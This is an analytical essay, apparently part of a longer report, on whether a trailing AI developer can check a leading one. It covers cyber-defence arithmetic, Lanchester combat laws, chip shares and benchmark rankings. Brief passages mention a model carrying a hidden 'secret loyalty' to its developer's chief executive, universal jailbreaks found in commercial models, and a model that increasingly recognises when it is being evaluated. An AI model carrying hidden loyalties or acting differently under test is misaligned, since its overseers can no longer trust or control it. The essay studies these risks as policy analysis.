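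Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They also think capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that the useful question is which measures would make that situation stable.

This is a fair answer to people who object that sabotage is dangerous, because if the threats are coming anyway, it is better for them to be clear. It is a weaker answer to people who doubt that sabotage would work. A state may badly want to stop a rival's project but not know where it is, or be unable to delay it for long.

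Some of these problems are easier when the state is dealing with a domestic supplier. The state can send inspectors to A's data centres or cut their power, and B's rank makes little difference to its ability to do so. But officials have to know that something is wrong. A secret loyalty would give them no visible project to sabotage, and once the disloyal model is running inside thousands of vehicles, destroying a data centre may come too late. The sabotage argument applies much better to a visible, gradual build-up than to the plot in the hypothetical.

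### Whether a defender can manage with less

The third argument is that the guard has advantages in the hacking contest itself. An intruder who wants to take over the guard's drones has to complete several steps, such as entering the network, gaining wider permissions and reaching the controls. The guard can defeat the intrusion by stopping any one of them. It also owns the network, so its analysts can read and change the code, while the intruder may have to work out the design from outside.

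A defender can stop most attacks even if it fails to block most of the individual steps. Suppose that an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and that A's models complete each one 90% of the time against an undefended network. The whole attack then succeeds 59% of the time. If B's models reduce the success rate at each step to 70%, the whole attack succeeds only 17% of the time.

But the attacker can try again. Ten independent attempts at 17% give about an 84% chance of at least one success. The guard regains most of its advantage if it notices failures. If each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting the guard, and the guard then shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's total chance of success drops to about 29%, even with unlimited attempts. These numbers are invented, and a better attacking model would probably also be better at hiding its failures. Still, the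 example suggests that a weak defender should put much of its effort into detecting intrusions.

Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and used one to help defend itself against an attack in 2026. He believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If he is right, a trailing defender does not have to find every flaw itself, because once anyone publishes a repair, every user of the software can install it. The network equipment maker Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, and the defender could run such tools on its own machines without the leader's permission.

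Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals cannot adapt that quickly. His objection is about how fast defenders act on what they know, and a better model would not help a hospital that takes months to install an update. The guard has a single chain of command and might move faster than a country's hospitals, although armed forces also have to test changes to their weapons before relying on them.

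Papadatos also argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities as open weights. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Closed models also have weaknesses, but their developers can repair them. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

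Whether an open release helps the guard depends on who is attacking. A's chief executive already has a stronger model and gains little from B's weights, so the release helps the guard more than it helps him. A criminal gang or a faction in the interior ministry may have had nothing comparable before, and the guard could end up worse off against them. If the guard relied on a closed model instead, the model might refuse to help test the guard's own network. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, because the model refused so consistently.

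A defender can plausibly manage with less ability than an attacker when it knows its own systems well, repairs them quickly and notices failed attacks. This advantage disappears for flaws that only A's newest model can find, because nobody else can publish a repair for them. The defender can reduce the number of such flaws without a better model by running less software and keeping its weapons off shared networks.

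## The case that computing power and numbers matter more than rank

The guard's chances depend partly on how many vehicles it has and how many copies B can run of a model at once. Some people think these quantities matter more than which developer is ahead. The army and the guard would fight with whatever they have installed, so a second-best model might match the best one if it runs on more chips or in more machines.

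If that is right, the state's job is easier, because it can buy the guard more vehicles and rent B more computers, whereas it can't make B's researchers invent things faster.

### Models as employees

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a company or country can do with its specialised AI chips. Most analysts who treat compute as the main measure of AI strength are writing about the United States and China. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this would not be decisive. He compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times a rival's compute can deploy about ten times as many, even if each is no better than the rival's.

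Heim also explains how a country short of chips can still build an excellent model. Training one model takes only a fraction of a country's compute. The shortage limits how many developers can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them, none of which a ranking of the best models measures.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also treats chips as decisive. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, gives a reason to own chips as well as use them, since foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that held a meaningful share of the world's compute. The US and Chinese governments seem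 to weigh quality and quantity differently. According to the bank JPMorganChase, US strategy concentrates on the most capable models, while China increasingly emphasises deployment at scale.

These arguments are mostly about economic strength. More employees produce more work, but a larger force of weaker machines might still lose a battle. Military theorists have a much older method for working out how many weak units equal a strong one.

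### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the results in a few lines. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let *r* and *g* be the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys per hour. If every unit can aim at an enemy, then:

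d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. The side that starts with the larger of these two terms wins. Under this **square law**, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units but to the square of their number. Numbers matter more because an extra unit both adds fire and gives the enemy another target.

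Under the **linear law**, the constant quantity is *rR* − *gG*, so doubling a force's numbers helps only as much as doubling its effectiveness. Lanchester had in mind hand-to-hand fighting, in which each soldier faces one opponent and any extra soldiers have to wait. The law also describes guns firing at random into an area, where extra units add fire but also make each enemy shell more likely to hit something.

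If a force's units are a fraction *e* as effective as the enemy's, it needs 1/*e* times as many units to match the enemy under the linear law, and 1/√*e* times as many under the square law.

| Effectiveness of each unit compared with the enemy's | Numbers needed, linear law | Numbers needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| One tenth | 10 times | 3.2 times |

Suppose A's chief executive sends 100 vehicles to the capital, and B's models make each guard vehicle half as effective as one of A's. To match them, the guard needs 200 vehicles under the linear law but only 142 under the square law. If each guard vehicle is a tenth as effective, the guard needs 1,000 under the linear law and 317 under the square law.

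The smaller figures assume that the guard can bring all its vehicles into the fight at once. MacKay gives an example in which the red force has twice as many units as the green force, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins a single battle. But if green can split red into two equal groups and fight them one after the other, green destroys both and still has nearly 60% of its own force. The guard in the hypothetical is spread over several garrisons, and A's models might use their advantage in planning to attack the garrisons one at a time.

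A very large advantage in quality can also overcome greater numbers in the open. MacKay describes a battle in which a few advanced units face so many weak ones that they always have a target, while the weak side can't use its extra numbers. Suppose 1,000 weak vehicles meet 100 strong ones that are each 50 times as effective. Under the square law, the weak side has twice the fighting strength, but in MacKay's version, the strong side has destroyed about 92% of its opponents by the time it has lost half its own vehicles.

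### Real battles and simulated drones

Neither law predicts real battles reliably. The usual example of a good fit is the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis in which the square law explained over 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law explained 90% and a logarithmic version 94%, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. At Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, the basic laws failed. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to the many chance events in combat. MacKay suspects that well-documented battles are usually series of small engagements, which the equations don't describe.

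MacKay also reports an estimate, drawn from a range of battles, that gives numbers much less weight. In a generalised formula, the exponent on numbers is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law, but the estimate is 0.7. At that value, a force half as effective as its enemy would need 2.7 times the numbers to match it, and a force a tenth as effective would need about 27 times. He warns that the best exponent varies so much between battles that the formula is of little use for predicting any particular one.

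There is even less evidence for AI agents, because no one has records of a battle between two forces run by AI models. The equations may also describe the wrong kind of contest. They count units that the enemy destroys, but a hacking agent that fails can start again, and one that succeeds might take over a thousand vehicles in a minute. Neither law allows for units that change sides. A force run by copies of one model might also lose all its vehicles at once, because the copies share the same flaws.

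The nearest substitute is a simulation by Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, in which a swarm of drones defends a valuable target against an attacking swarm. They varied the number of drones on each side, their rates of fire and the ranges of their weapons. The number of defenders needed rose as the ratio of the attackers' rate of fire to the defenders', to the power of about 0.6. The square law would give an exponent of 0.5 and the linear law 1. Defenders that fired half as fast as the attackers needed about 1.5 times as many drones as defenders that fired as fast as the attackers. The attackers never fired more than twice as fast as the defenders in these runs, so the result can't be extrapolated to drones a tenth as effective.

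Below a critical weapon range, the defenders needed 10 to 100 times as many drones, so numbers were no longer an affordable substitute for range. The drones' behaviour also mattered. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with the same weapons and flight performance. Only the attackers steered around their opponents, and they destroyed every defender and the target.

In a second simulation, underwater vehicles searched an area while some of them broke down or came under attack. Vehicles that shared their data covered more ground than vehicles that didn't, and Clark and colleagues could not convert one set of results into the other by multiplying by a constant. Better software can therefore change how much each extra machine is worth. If B's models are worse, treating them as "half as effective" and ordering twice as many vehicles may not make up the difference. Clark and colleagues have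 not yet checked the simulated dynamics against real hardware.

### Who has the chips

The best public figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from company filings, power use and data-centre construction. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five US developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

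| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap enough that Google DeepMind may have been first. OpenAI's chip total roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a developer a year behind it would have had only about a quarter as many chips.

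OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use rather than owning it, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

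Some developers rent computing capacity from their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic, and SpaceX rents capacity to both. If B rented its computers from A's parent company, the guard could lose thousands of copies of B's models just when A's chief executive wanted them shut down. A state that relies on numbers should not count chips that the leader can switch off.

A government that wanted to expand B's capacity quickly might find chips outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) at probably under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million. But the government would probably have to take those chips from other users. Chip production was limiting the whole industry in 2026, and the Center for a New American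 Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new factories take years to build.

The gap in AI compute between the United States and China is much wider than the gap between leading US companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Heim's 2025 commentary put the ratio at roughly ten to one, although the shares in its chart, 77% and 12%, give a little over six to one.

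Smuggling makes the figure for China's compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered the country illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone used. Domestic production won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

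China already makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The larger cluster would also use more energy, and it would be harder to spread a single task across so many chips.

### Seventy runs for the price of one

A trailing model can be so cheap to run that its owner can afford many more attempts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared costs on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to attack from start to finish. A run of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, two closed models from Anthropic. The same run cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight Chinese models. One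 Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 runs on DeepSeek's model.

On shorter cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and says that real costs may differ.

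The saving looks much smaller next to a cheap American model. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities overall. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. So the leader can also offer a weaker model at a low price. A could put a small model in most of the army's vehicles and save its best one for planning, leaving B little cost advantage.

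Price is also an imperfect guide to how many copies the guard could run. The seller may charge more or less than a copy costs to run, and money won't help if B has no spare chips.

### The version in the vehicle

Armed forces can't install a new model in thousands of vehicles on the day a developer releases it. They have to test it with their weapons, approve it, load it unit by unit and retrain the people who supervise it. By then, the developer may have released a better model. When vehicles clash, the relevant gap is the one between the two sides' installed models, and it may differ greatly from the gap between the newest releases.

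Let *L* be B's lag behind A in months, and let *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> be the ages in months of the versions that the army and the guard have installed. The guard's software is then *L* + *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub> months behind the army's. Suppose B is six months behind A and the army's version is 18 months old. If the guard's version is nine months old, the guard's software is three months ahead of the army's. If the guard's version is 24 months old, it is a year behind. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slow procurement could double B's lag and how fast procurement could cancel it.

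This gives the state another way to strengthen the guard, but quick updates leave less time to look for hidden flaws or a secret loyalty. The state can control the timing of updates by using an open-weight model, which, as AISI points out, the provider can't change.

The delay protects the guard only from models that someone has to install. A's chief executive could attack the guard's networks from A's own data centres with a model that finished training last week. If the army's vehicles take their instructions from those data centres, A could upgrade the vehicles overnight too. The installed version matters most for machines that carry their own model and must work offline.

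### Jobs that more attempts don't finish

Low running costs make it easier for a weak model to keep trying. If it breaks into a network on 5% of its attempts, 45 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. At $1.19 each, all 45 would cost about $54, less than a single run on Opus.

Running more copies of a model doesn't help if they all get stuck in the same place. AISI gave each model ten runs at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace on average with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long task. If it lacked the skill, a hundred more copies will probably stop at step 11 too.

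The range also had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network each failure might give the intruder away. Repetition works best when a failure does little harm and someone can recognise a success, as when a programmer can run code to see if it works. But the guard might get only one chance to choose which road to block.

Computing power and numbers help B with some jobs more than others. If B has to replace A in routing the army's supplies, more chips let it handle more convoys, provided its models can plan a route at all. Analysts looking for a plot can have thousands of copies of B's models read all of the army's logs. But more copies won't help if A's model has disguised a secret loyalty in a way that B's models don't recognise.

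### When the leader has more of everything

Heim's argument can also count against a follower. He uses it to show that the United States would stay ahead even if China's models were just as good, so it doesn't support the case for a follower with weaker models and fewer chips.

Having fewer copies would be a greater disadvantage under the square law than under the linear law. OpenAI's estimated compute is about 2.8 times SpaceXAI's. If each company ran copies in proportion to its chips, SpaceXAI's copies would have to be 2.8 times as effective to match OpenAI's under the linear law, and about eight times as effective under the square law. A follower could run more copies in an emergency by pausing its research, but so could the leader. OpenAI, for example, used only about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers.

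Still, the developer with the most chips doesn't always have the strongest model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the third most compute at the end of 2025, and considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. A few months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. A compute lead of this size seems too small to determine how the top US developers rank.

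How far the objection applies to the guard depends on whether the fight is physical or over the guard's networks. The state decides how many vehicles the guard owns, regardless of how many data centres A has, and it could give the guard twice as many as the army can send to the capital at short notice. In a fight over the guard's networks, however, A can use every chip it controls. To give B more chips than A, the state would have to build or requisition data centres on a scale that A's chief executive would almost certainly notice.

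## How far apart the leading closed laboratories are

A state that wants two suppliers of similar ability first has to find out how good each one is. Developers and independent testers publish many test results, but a single test can't distinguish between strong models once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index can only score models with published test results, so it measures only the publicly known part of a developer's lead.

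### How the index is built

Epoch AI draws on 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that give each model a score. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and different models have taken different ones. Epoch AI handles both problems with an item response model, a statistical method that places AI models and tests on one scale. It estimates a capability *C* for each AI model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *s* for each benchmark, so that:

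expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher, and the benchmark soon becomes too easy for all models. With a shallow slope, the same rise in score requires a larger gain in capability.

Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores rather than setting it by hand. If models that score 80% on one benchmark get only 30% on another, the second must be harder, and a high score on it is evidence of greater capability. Because some models have taken several of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can also compare two models that have never taken the same test. It requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. It runs some of the tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, because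 a developer might report only its flattering results.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's score can change when new results come in for other models.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a model two points ahead could complete tasks about a third longer. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. The ECI is therefore safer to use for ranking developers, or for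 dating when each reached a given level, than for measuring how much better one is than another.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new version gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

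Perfect scores are a problem for this method because, in the formula above, an expected score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability. Somebody has to choose a slightly lower figure to use instead, and Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The choice will matter more as the best models master more of the tests.

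### Seventeen changes of lead

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count of 17 lead changes from then to June 2026, with the median model staying on top for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

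The count of 17 changes in the record-holding model exaggerates how evenly the companies shared the lead, because a company often beats its own record. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 times up to November 2026 that the record passed from one company to another. In scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026, OpenAI's models held the record from August 2025 until at least June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

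Some changes in the lead were also too small to be sure of. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place in June with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, Anthropic's first lead in over a year. But in Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. Each model's confidence interval was more than ten points wide, so the two companies were effectively level.

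OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September with 169 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on 9 November with 174, a score that Bogaart and colleagues consider above the trend. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

In the hypothetical state, this means that the leader and follower would change places over time. Suppose the army uses OpenAI's models and the guard uses Anthropic's. Anthropic was level with OpenAI in June, behind in September, ahead in early November and level again by the end of that month. A guard with such a supplier would usually have models nearly equal to the army's, which is enough even under the strictest view of counterweights.

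But a plotter can choose when to act. If two companies take turns in front, each chief executive gets a few weeks with the better model, and one whose plan needs only a single night could wait for those weeks. The average gap therefore slightly overstates the protection that a trailing developer provides. The relevant measure is the largest gap that the plotter can foresee and use.

### Two points on the index, thirty on a test

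A small difference on the ECI can correspond to a large difference in performance on a particular task. For example, if two models have ECI scores of 164 and 166, the formula predicts that they will score 94% and 96% on a hypothetical easy benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 1, it predicts 27% and 73%.

Real models also have particular strengths that a single number can't represent. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives September 2026 scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. On software engineering benchmarks alone, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. A guard that mainly wanted its models to repair code would have had reason to consider Anthropic the leader.

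The gap was much wider on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Its organiser, ARC Prize, runs models in a harness, the software that passes them each situation and records their moves. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Opus 5 had set the previous summer's record of 30.2% on the official test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

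The two companies were two points apart on the index, but these two models were more than 30 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Opus 5 dates from July and Fable 5.1 was newer. But Anthropic led in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% under the same official conditions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Within about six weeks, OpenAI went from a quarter of Anthropic's score to twice that score.

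OpenAI disputed the July result. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its own software, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and summarises old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that the model then beat Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It has since added a second set-up, the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's reasoning and compresses long conversations, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with this set-up.

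The Standard figure is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter figure may be closer to what an army would get, because an army would use each model with the best software its developer could supply. The difference between the two harnesses was larger than the gap between most rival models, so a trailing developer could make up some of its lag with good surrounding software.

By November the test no longer separated the leaders in this second set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

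Robotics tests, which come closest to the guard's vehicles, have produced conflicting results. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On an early version of a robotics test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. On a third test, Ember-0, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41%, about double the previous record. The state would have to test both suppliers on its own vehicles to learn which was ahead, and the result might differ by type of vehicle.

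### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI's scores from mid-June 2026 put the five large US developers on one scale. In the table, a developer's lag is the time between the date any model first reached that developer's best score and 16 June.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score (confidence interval) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) | Level, within the error |
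| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) | 4 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) | 6 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) | 10 months |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic were within three months of the best. All five were within a year, as were four Chinese developers that scored higher than SpaceXAI. The intervals are wide, so each lag could easily be wrong by some months.

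A developer's lag also grows between its releases. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, the best models had reached that level only two weeks earlier. Google then released nothing that scored higher until June, so its lag grew to four months. A state that signed a contract with Google in February would have thought Google was nearly level with the leader.

By November Google had caught up. Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a rival to the ECI. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put it one point ahead of Opus 5.5, two ahead of GPT-6 Astra and nine ahead of Meta's best model, Muse Wonder. Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. According to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026),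 GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, five points more than its predecessor, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 60.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were therefore within three months of the best at the end of November 2026. Meta was close to the three-month limit. Its Muse Wonder scored about 50, and GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57 on the same version of the index, had come out in early September. That put Meta almost three months behind, or more if some earlier model had already reached 50.

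SpaceXAI's position in November is less certain. Its Grok 4.7 did better than Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work (office tasks) in the Artificial Analysis tests, as did Muse Wonder. A developer that is months behind overall may still be the best choice for some of the guard's staff work.

The two indexes also differ on which developer was ahead before Fable 5.2 appeared. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 two points above GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch AI thought Astra was probably more capable. The indexes use different tests and weightings, so when the leaders are this close, the choice of index can determine which one counts as the follower.

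### Models that few people can use

The comparisons so far cover only models that have been on sale or that outsiders have scored. Claude Mythos Preview gave the public its clearest view of the part of the gap that these comparisons miss. In April 2026 Anthropic offered the model only to its Project Glasswing partners. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which, like Mythos Preview, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. That doesn't prove the two models were equal, but if they were close, Anthropic's partners had only a few weeks to repair their systems before a rival sold something similar.

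A few weeks is a short lag by the standards of the ECI, but it may be long enough for a plot. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in only those few weeks, so it must have been far along with the model when Anthropic announced Glasswing. The two companies were therefore probably closer than they looked to anyone who knew only which models were on sale.

All three leading developers restricted some of their best hacking tools later in the year:

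- Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 has looser ones for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos.
- OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, it found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser that nobody had known about.
- Google gave cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon first, through a programme called Fairwind.

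Such restrictions make a general ranking a poor guide to hacking ability. Fable's ECI score indicates fairly well how Mythos reasons, but not which tasks it will carry out on a network. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may have a low general score but be very capable in its own field, so GPT-6 Cyber might rank below models it would easily beat at breaking into the guard's systems.

Other models are used only inside the company. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an internal Anthropic system called Model 4, while the released Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. For Model 4, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. thezvi considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close in capability, which suggests that Anthropic's internal models were only modestly ahead of its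 released ones in November.

OpenAI's unreleased models are harder to place because rankings don't include models that a developer holds back. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released externally to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached the threshold earlier. Artificial Analysis compares GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, with GPT-6.1 Sol, but it compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems not to have released a 6.1 version of its larger model.

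Developers can measure their own unreleased models in ways that outsiders can't check. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research organisation, Anthropic has a private version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The private scores aren't comparable with the public ones. A's chief executive might therefore know B's position on A's private scale, because A can test B's released models, while B and the state can't place A's unreleased models at all.

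### Too large or too small

Public rankings can overstate a lead as well as understate it. Let *L* be B's lag behind A in released models, in months, and let *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> be how many months each company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. The true lag is *L* + *h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose B looks one month behind. If A is holding back three months of progress and B one, the true lag is three months. If those figures are reversed, B is a month ahead.

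In the second week of November 2026, comparing released models overstated how far OpenAI trailed. The top score on the ECI had risen by 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 1.6 a month. At that rate, OpenAI looked about three months behind when Fable 5.2 came out five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released a model of the same standard. It must already have had most of that model's ability when Fable 5.2 came out, so the apparent three-month lead was mostly due to release dates.

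Release dates will often mislead buyers because the leading companies launch new models so frequently. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the interval between releases across the industry at two to six weeks. A ranking taken the day after one company's launch favors that company, and its rival may look just as good a month later.

Test settings can also exaggerate a lead. Fable 5.2 is three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index when it runs at maximum effort, which uses the most computing power. thezvi notes that the two tie at 62 one setting lower. If the guard had to run thousands of copies at once, it might not have enough computing power for maximum effort, and the tie would be the more useful comparison.

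Rankings can also hide a lead. Tests that are too easy compress the scores at the top, as ARC-AGI-3 did in November. A follower that trains its models to do well on particular benchmarks more than the leader does will look closer than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training can make its index overestimate some models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes any test a less certain guide to how a model will behave in use.

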